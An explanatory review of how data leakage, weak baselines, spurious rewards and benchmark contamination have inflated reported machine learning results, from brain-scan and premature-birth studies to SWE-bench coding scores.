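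Verstynen and Körding then removed the selection of words and regions. Accuracy fell to 59% with the original regions but all 30 words, to 65% with the original words but all the regions, and to 41% with all the words and all the regions. The last figure means that 14 of 34 people were classified correctly, which is within the normal range for guessing, although they describe it as well below chance. It doesn't prove that the scans contain no signal, since a weak one could be lost among so many uninformative features.

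Verstynen and Körding could not reconstruct the original feature selection exactly, because Just and colleagues had not released all their code. But the April 2023 retraction notice said that Just's team had confirmed the flaw while revising their reply to Verstynen and Körding, and that the features "were tuned to that particular dataset".

People had raised doubts much earlier. *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (Retraction Watch, 2023) quotes one of the journal's reviewers, who had objected before publication, and reports that the study led to a $3.8 million federal grant. In a published critique, Dukart and several co-authors (2021) called for strict nested cross-validation, in which researchers choose the features again within each training set, leaving out the person they are about to test. One of those co-authors, Simon Eickhoff, opposed the retraction and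 told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to keep the article online next to the critiques (*High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*, 2023).

### Premature birth

Many papers have used one small public dataset to predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. The dataset has 300 recordings, each from a different pregnancy, and only 38 of those pregnancies ended in premature birth. Several papers reported near-perfect predictions, although doctors still find premature labour hard to predict.

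Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine learning studies of this dataset and judged that only three had sound methods. They concluded that researchers in 11 of the others had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. Oversampling means adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome so that a model doesn't learn to ignore it. It is harmless if researchers first set the test recordings aside and add examples only to the training set.

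Creating artificial recordings before splitting the data causes two problems. To balance 38 premature births against 262 others, a team has to create 224 artificial recordings. Suppose it makes each one by blending two real premature recordings, then splits everything at random for five-fold cross-validation. Each real premature recording contributes to about 12 artificial ones, and about nine of those are in the training set when the real one is in the test set. The model has therefore trained on several near-copies of the recording it has to classify. The second problem is that about 85% of the "premature births" in the test set are artificial.

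Two more of the 24 studies cut recordings into segments and risked putting segments from one woman into both the training and test sets. The remaining eight tested their models on a subset of the data, usually chosen to balance the groups. That makes the results unstable and unrepresentative of real use, but it isn't leakage in the ordinary sense. The Princeton University list counts all 21 studies as affected because its definition of leakage includes sampling bias. Under a narrower definition, the number would be 13.

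The three sound studies show roughly what results look like without leakage. One raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new measurement. Another correctly identified 68% of the premature births and 71% of the others. The third reported 89% accuracy on a subset where always predicting a full-term birth gives 86%. Vandewiele and colleagues also rebuilt the 11 oversampling studies to check their suspicion. When they had to guess missing details, they chose the options most favourable to the original authors.

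These results overturn the claim of near-perfect prediction but leave open whether the recordings improve prediction slightly. Vandewiele and colleagues mention that one of their reviewers called the errors quite obvious. They replied that this was the point, since so many journals had published papers containing them.

### COVID-19 scans

During the first year of the pandemic, hundreds of papers described models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) screened 415 such papers and kept the 62 that documented their methods well enough to assess. They judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use.

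Princeton University's list attributes leakage to 16 of the 62 COVID-19 papers. The problems included missing test sets, duplicate images in training and test data, and unrepresentative samples. The duplicates often came from public collections that people had assembled from existing ones and released under a new name, so a team could train on one and test on another without realising that they shared images. Several papers also used X-rays of young children as examples of patients without COVID-19, so a model could succeed by telling children from adults.

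Other papers failed for more ordinary reasons, such as having too few patients or no test on data from another hospital. So for most of the 62, the review shows that the evidence was too weak to support using the model. Nobody retested each model on clean data, so the review doesn't show how many of the claims would have held up.

### Binding between drugs and proteins

Researchers are still finding leakage of this kind. To help design drugs, many groups have trained models on the PDBbind database to predict how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein, then tested them on the CASF benchmark. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the two datasets and found that 49% of the test cases had a close match in the training data, with similar proteins, similar molecules in similar positions, and similar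 binding strengths.

The training data contained so many close matches to the test cases that a method could do well without learning any chemistry. Graber and colleagues predicted each test case's binding strength by averaging those of the five most similar training cases. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values, which was competitive with some published neural networks.

They then removed the close matches, along with some repetitive training data, and retrained two leading models. The typical error of one, Pafnucy, rose from 1.05 to 1.48 units. Each unit is a factor of ten in binding strength, so its predictions went from being off by a typical factor of 11 to a factor of 30. The error of the other model, GenScore, rose much less. On the cleaned data, both models still had smaller errors than the lookup method, so the claim that they predict binding holds in a weaker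 form.

Graber and colleagues also presented their own model, which had the smallest error of the three after cleaning, at 1.31 units. That comparison deserves some caution because their model initially did much worse on the cleaned data, and they improved it by substantially changing its design. If they used the benchmark score to choose among those changes, they introduced a milder leak. They could also retrain only two rival models, because most other teams had not released usable code or data.

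Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had already published a different cleaned version of the same database. The correlations of several published models fall by 0.10 to 0.20 on it, according to *HonestAffinity* (2026). The old scores may still be a fair guide for a chemist modifying a known drug for a well-studied protein, because the chemist has similar cases to learn from. They are a poor guide to new proteins and new kinds of molecule, where good predictions would be most valuable.

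Some groups had reported accuracies above 95% for predicting from their sequences alone whether two proteins interact. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off at about 65% for a range of models when leakage was reduced.

### Earthquake aftershocks: a disputed charge

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network could predict where aftershocks would occur. They trained it on more than 131,000 pairs of earthquakes and aftershocks, using calculated changes in underground stress as the input. On separate test data it had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a standard formula from earthquake physics.

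The data scientist Rajiv Shah raised one of two objections to the aftershock study in 2019. He argued that its test was leaky because closely related earthquakes appeared in both the training and test sets. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade disputed this, replying that they were earthquake scientists who had used machine learning to gain insight into the pattern of aftershocks, and that they had succeeded.

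The original paper gives good reason to doubt that leakage explains the network's score. DeVries and colleagues found that simple measures of stress, such as the largest change in shear stress, each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. Nobody fits these measures to earthquake data, so overlap between the training and test sets can't affect them. If they give nearly the same predictions as the network, that overlap can't have contributed much to its score.

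The other objection has held up better. *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) matched the network's AUC with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. *Nature* published the critique and left the original paper in place. The stress pattern still predicts aftershocks better than the standard formula on the original test, but finding it did not require deep learning. The network looked so impressive largely because DeVries and colleagues had compared it with a weak baseline.

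## Which reported advances vanished in a fair comparison?

The aftershock network's score held up, but its advantage disappeared once critics compared it with a stronger baseline. The same has happened to whole lines of research, often without any leakage. The new methods worked as reported, but older methods did as well or better when researchers put equal effort into them.

Most of that trouble comes from tuning. Nearly every method has settings to choose, such as how fast a network learns. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each is normally distributed across its possible settings, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. A team tries 50 settings for its new method but runs the old one on its default settings, which are no better than average. The best of 50 settings will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method reaches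 about 76.7% and the old one 70%. This lead can survive a test on fresh data, because the chosen settings really are better. It disappears only when someone tries 50 settings for the old method too.

### Recommendations and image search

A recommender system suggests films, products or articles based on what people chose before. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers proposing neural networks for this task. They asked the original teams for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce only seven of the papers.

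They compared those seven with simple methods, most of which look for people or items with similar histories. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method, and used the settings for the networks that the inventors had reported as best on the same data.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The exception, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the best simple method, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. On a dataset called Epinions, one network put the item held back for testing among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while ranking items by popularity did so 54% of the time.

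Another network, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on its inventors' published split of a film dataset. The test set in that split favoured popular films far more than a random split would. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as the popularity ranking and much worse than the other simple methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the inventors about the split but received no explanation.

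Many of the original papers gave too little information about how their teams tuned the older methods. Teams also tended to compare new networks with earlier networks, such as neural collaborative filtering, which had become a standard baseline. But simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets, and the linear model beat it on the other. A team could therefore beat the supposed state of the art and still perform worse than a much older method.

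Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found in an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. These studies don't show how the networks that the researchers could not reproduce would have performed.

Copied scores made many comparisons unfair in deep metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together so that people can search by image. Papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training formula from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that some of the low scores for older formulas seemed to come from a single 2016 paper. That paper's code used only a small fraction of the available comparisons between pictures. It also set a key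 margin to 1 for the triplet loss, another old formula, although the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later teams cited the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

Some teams also started from a better network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while competing methods used GoogleNet. Before any training for the task, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on a benchmark of bird photographs and GoogleNet scores 41.1%.

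Newer methods' lead over a 2006 method shrank to a few points at most when Musgrave and colleagues ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on the same network, with 50 rounds of tuning for each. When they combined four trained copies of each model, the 2006 method came first on photographs of birds. Its top match was the right species 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best newer method. The best newer methods led by about four points on photographs of cars and three on photographs of products.

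### Forecasts that lost to simple rules

In civil war prediction, no corrected model beat a rule that repeats last year's outcome. Google Flu Trends lost to a similar rule. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Search data was available almost at once, while official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to appear. Google's team chose the search terms by checking 50 million candidates for those that best matched 1,152 past data points, so terms could easily have matched by coincidence.

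Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, reported that Google's search-based flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures, which Google's estimates were supposed to improve on, had an average error about a third smaller. The searches did contain useful information, since combining them with the CDC figures cut the error to less than half of Google's. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

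Researchers had also skipped an obvious rival when they applied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to long-range forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. One of these transformers, Informer, won a best-paper award at a major AI conference in 2021. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noticed that the older methods in these comparisons forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast into the next, so their errors piled up. The transformers mostly forecast all the steps at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference explained much of the transformers' lead, and built the simplest model that also forecasts everything at once:

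*future values* = *W* × *past values*,

where *W* is a table of weights. Each forecast is just a weighted sum of past values.

On nine standard datasets, this model and two slight variants usually had errors 20% to 50% lower than the best of five transformers. On one dataset of temperatures from electrical equipment, the simple models and the best transformer had nearly equal errors. On exchange rates, even repeating the last known value gave errors 31% to 45% lower than the best transformer's. These results overturned the claim that the transformers of the time were better at such forecasts, at least on the benchmarks the transformers' inventors had chosen.

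In a recent case from biology, researchers want to predict how a cell responds when they switch genes on or off, because there are far too many combinations to test. Several groups have built foundation models for cells, which are large networks trained on data from millions of cells and meant for many uses. Two of these groups said their models could make such predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

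One dataset came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. Seven models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the results for the other half. A simple baseline added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. If activating gene A raises the activity of some third gene by 2 units and activating gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though it used no data on pairs.

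Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions of what happens when a single gene is altered, using genes whose alteration did not appear in the training data. None of the five models they could test this way consistently beat a linear model, or even a rule that always predicts the average outcome in the training data.

The original comparisons had been easier. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes three rivals to GEARS, one of the two other networks, for single genes: a rule that predicts no change, a method that spreads effects along a map of gene interactions, and an earlier network called CPA, which its designers had never meant for unseen genes. The developers of scGPT, a foundation model, did include a linear model, but it appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene.

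Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair, and asked the original developers to review their code. The main limitation is that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the best deep networks. Tests on ten datasets with *Systema*, a 2025 evaluation framework, showed that simple averages performed about as well as three leading methods.

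### Faster than what?

A weak baseline can greatly inflate a claimed speedup. Engineers simulate fluids by solving equations on a grid, which can be slow, so many teams have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared the speed of such a network with a standard method, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster. They judged that 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison and two were doubtful.

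McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each comparison was at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for the equation in question, since some are orders of magnitude slower than others. The first check matters because a standard method can also run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. On a two-dimensional grid, making the cells eight times wider reduces their number by a factor of 64 and usually allows time steps eight times longer, so the work falls by a factor of about 500. A team that compares a rough network with a very precise standard calculation will credit the network with a speed-up that anyone could get from a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that a method could even look far faster than itself if a rough run were compared with a precise one.

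They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The five most cited of the ten came out as follows:

| Citations by July 2023 | Problem | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 941 | Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 911 | A substance carried along by a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
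| 429 | Fluid flow in two dimensions | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 382 | A simplified flow equation | 4 to 8 times fewer values to compute | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| 230 | A simplified flow equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim's review overturned seven claims and shrank three. Nobody has rerun most of the 60 papers with weak baselines, so their claims are unsupported rather than disproved. The ten weren't a random sample, since the reviewers mostly picked highly cited papers on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where standard methods may be especially strong. But they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so 60 could be an undercount. Papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements.

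Papers mostly didn't report unflattering comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a type of network that researchers already knew to be slower than standard methods. Only five mentioned its relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods.

Research on protecting image classifiers has a similar problem with weak attacks. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, and a defence will look strong if its inventors try only attacks it happens to block. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use to find a damaging change, and attackers can get around that.

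### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

In 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning greatly improved language models' mathematical ability. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a program marks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The baseline is the same model before this training, and testers can easily understate its ability by using an unsuitable prompt, cutting its answers short or failing to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

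Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers that had drawn wide attention online and found that most had substantially understated the model's score before training. In quite a few cases, the model's score after training was lower than its correct score before training.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 points, while giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Shao and colleagues meant this partly as a warning, because many researchers were testing their methods only on Qwen, and random rewards often failed to help models from other families.

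Earlier work reported that a language model's score rose from about 49% by about 29 points after training with correct rewards, and by about 21 points after training with random rewards. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured a starting score of 64.3% for the same model with a standard prompt and suitable settings. If the reported final scores are right, the gain was about 14 points with correct rewards and about 6 with random rewards.

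That subtraction may be too harsh, because better testing might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because they knew of no released copies of those models. But Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that different teams had trained from the same starting model. Measured the same way before and after training, these gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning with real rewards evidently helps this model, but the improvement is about half of the 29 points.

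Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so any gain must come from something the model could already do. Some of the gain may come from prompting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reported that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score by about 19 points over Qwen's default prompt.

The training algorithm, GRPO, is another likely cause. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two options with equal average rewards, so it should have favoured neither. It drifted toward whichever option the model was more likely to choose at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not. Shao and colleagues traced this bias to a rule in GRPO that limits the size of each update. The rule can strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information, which raises the score if those habits suit mathematics.

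Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes them to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that probably weren't in Qwen's own training data, and links the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's answers are.

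Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested nine models that various teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same small model, which had already learned from the worked solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They averaged ten runs per model because one popular test, the 2024 edition of a US mathematics competition called AIME, has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, showed robust gains across the benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME questions, compared with 28.7% for the starting model, and 30.3% on the 2025 questions, compared with 22.3%. Another project, OpenRS, had published gains of 10% to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no gain they could distinguish from chance.

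Reinforcement learning did produce clear gains on models that had not had this extra teaching. The reinforcement learning retests covered only small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). The results are therefore weak evidence about the far larger training runs at AI companies.

### Did the newer methods catch up?

A later transformer generally beat the linear model on the same time-series benchmarks. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this model, which takes in short stretches of a series instead of single moments. On electricity use at the shortest forecasting range, its squared error was 0.129, only about 8% below the linear model's 0.140, while the best of the earlier transformers had an error of 0.193. A 2025 survey, *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, still cites the linear model's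 earlier victory as a reason to question how well transformers forecast over long ranges.

For gene perturbation, the answer is still unclear. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures of accuracy and concludes that "the jury is still out". Simple methods still match or beat deep models in some comparisons. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported this result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

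The comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also suggests that progress might come from training on gene-switching experiments. The only approach that consistently beat all the others on unseen genes was a linear model first trained on such experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of ordinary cells helped only a little.

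## How far have contamination and broken tests distorted language model scores?

Companies train language models on billions of web pages, and most benchmarks are on the web too, so contamination is hard to avoid. Scoring is also harder than it was for earlier systems such as image classifiers, which give one label that is right or wrong. A language model may write a program, and many different programs can do the same job. Both problems affected SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that became the standard measure of AI coding ability.

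### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each task starts from a real repair:

1. Someone reports a bug or asks for a change on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers call this report an issue.
2. A developer on the project changes the code and adds tests for the change.
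3. The benchmark's creators restore the code to its earlier state. The model receives this code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix or tests.
4. The model edits the code, and a program runs two sets of tests on the result. One set failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The other set passed both times, so a failure there means that the model has broken something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

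The developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, which is their weak point. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to reject it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a correct fix, and rejected 68.3% overall. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

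OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, compared with 16% on the original. The new version contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated what models could do. The announcement also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already.

### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

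In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one task, a developer had fixed three problems at once and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

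The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks evidently accept some fixes, but they might also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures can't reveal.

OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, a popular tool for building websites, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

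OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, adapting the questions over 15 turns. All three reproduced the developer's fix, or word-for-word details of the task, in at least some cases. Gemini reproduced one fix exactly when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other companies to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

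SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public, but it also draws them from the histories of existing projects. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited these tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description specified a single space, but its hidden test required two.

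OpenAI withdrew its advice to use Pro five months after giving it. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit. Other researchers therefore can't simply drop the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

The best score on Pro is hard to reconcile with the audit. The engineers judged lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. Another 24.7% had faults that tend to make correct fixes fail. If correct fixes always failed on those tasks, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. At least five points must therefore have come from those tasks. The model may have guessed, remembered or looked up the hidden requirements, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

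### Errors in both directions

Strict tests lower a model's score, while lax tests and exposure to the answers raise it. Several groups have looked for lax tests in SWE-bench Verified, which normally runs only the test files that the developer changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the fixes from three AI tools and found that 7.8% of the accepted fixes were wrong. Discounting these lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

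*SWE-ABS* (2026) used tougher tests and rejected about 20% of the accepted fixes from the 30 leading systems (2,184 of 11,041). In one task, 25 fixes had passed even though they left out a step that converts passwords to text, because the original test tried only passwords that were already text. But tougher tests can also be too strict, so 20% may be too high. *UTBoost* (2025) counted tasks rather than fixes and found that 26 of the 500 had inadequate tests.

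According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues checked successful fixes by hand in 2024 and found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution in 32.67% of cases.

An invented example shows how these errors can combine. Suppose a model can truly fix 80% of Verified's tasks, or 400 of 500, and that 82 tasks have tests that reject any fix without some hidden detail. If the model can fix 80% of those too, strict tests cost it about 66 tasks. The upward errors depend on how much the model remembers and how many wrong fixes the tests accept:

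| | Few upward errors | More upward errors | Many upward errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can truly fix | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct fixes that strict tests reject | −66 | −66 | −66 |
| Of these, fixes that pass because the model remembers the hidden detail | 0 | +31 | +31 |
| Wrong fixes that lax tests accept | +10 | +30 | +30 |
| Fixes the model remembers but could not have worked out | 0 | 0 | +40 |
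| Score | 344 (69%) | 395 (79%) | 435 (87%) |

In the middle column the score is almost exactly right, although the tests misjudged dozens of fixes. Nobody has measured all these quantities for the same model, so a model's score could be too high or too low overall. Memorization also makes some scores more accurate. If a test requires a particular name, a model that has memorized the name can pass with a correct fix that would otherwise be marked wrong.

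Testing that fails to draw out a model's full ability can also lower its score. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the software researchers built around it.

### Measuring contamination by recall

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers mostly have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. One way is to prompt the model for details it could give only if it had already seen the task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people reveal each Verified issue to a model piece by piece and look in its answers for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

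Tests of whether models have memorized a benchmark need a comparison with material outside it, because models can also guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models identified the right file without looking it up as much as 76% of the time on SWE-bench's projects. They did so up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark, so most of the 76% could be guesswork or general knowledge.

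A model that recalls a fix has seen it before, but might have solved the task without it. A model may also fail to use a fix it has seen. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 tasks that ten leading systems all failed, although the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of these tasks, the systems had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Researchers can also check a model's answers for signs of copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' successful solutions with the original developers' code and found little resemblance, but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. It also reports that Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 might have memorised, and excluded those tasks from its headline scores.

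### Fresh questions of the same kind

Researchers can measure how much contamination raises a score by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. The best-known example involves GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems from human writers for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

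The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked this. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that were released before GSM8K, or trained only on data from before its release, also did about equally well on both sets.

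Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the gap appeared across nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed almost no gap. Even the models with a gap could do school arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the gaps. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned GSM8K's test problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model had a large gap although it assigned the problems a fairly low probability. Another, Llemma, had almost no gap even though its training data contained a few of the problems. The gaps may also have arisen because developers trained on problems written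 to resemble GSM8K, or picked the version of their model that scored best on it.

New software repair tasks are expensive to produce, so Chen and colleagues disguised existing ones. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination.

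Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, which makes the result harder to interpret. Names help programmers understand code, and one example changes "QuerySet", which suggests a set of database queries, to "LedgerSuite". Such a change could confuse even a model that had never seen the project. To check for this, Chen and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks from after its release, which it could not have memorized. It solved 17.27% of them whether or not the code was disguised.

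That control is weaker than it looks. On Verified, the disguise cut this model's score by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.6%. A similar cut on the new tasks would have lowered the number it solved from 19 to 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The drop on Verified may also partly reflect the model's familiarity with the projects rather than remembered answers, since renaming everything in Django would slow down an experienced Django developer too.

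### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised anything written after its cutoff, the date its training data end, so a higher score on older tasks than on newer ones may be a sign of contamination. It may also mean that the newer tasks are harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, which come from a different collection, and much of that gap could be due to the difference in difficulty.

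Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using dates to divide up the tasks within Verified. To test whether a model had trained on a project, they first gave it the beginnings of unusual snippets of the project's code and checked whether it could complete them exactly. Then they checked whether the developer's fix was still in the project's code just before the model's cutoff. If it was, the model had probably seen the fix. On three models with public training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks with an AUC of around 0.9.

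The method flagged about two-thirds of Verified's tasks for most of the leading systems. The top system solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 unflagged ones (74.7%). Across the ten leading systems as of October 2025, scores were four to eight percentage points lower on the unflagged tasks than on the full set. Scores fell by 42.5% of their original value for models from 2023, but by as little as 5.2% for models from 2025.

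Wu and colleagues also report that contamination matters most for hard repairs, because scores on those estimated to take one to four hours fell by more than 20% when flagged tasks were excluded. This finding rests on very few tasks. The top system solved 19 of all 42 tasks in this group and nine of the 25 unflagged ones, about two fewer than it would have solved at the rate for the whole group. The other leading systems showed similar drops, but they were tested on almost the same tasks, so their results add little independent evidence.

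The overall estimate could be too high or too low. The unflagged tasks are mostly ones whose fixes developers later changed or removed, and these may be unusually hard. They may also be contaminated, since a model might have learned the original fix from an older copy of the code or an online discussion. Still, a drop of four to eight points is small compared with the rise in scores since 2024, when GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks. Most of that rise was probably real, although lax tests might account for some of it.

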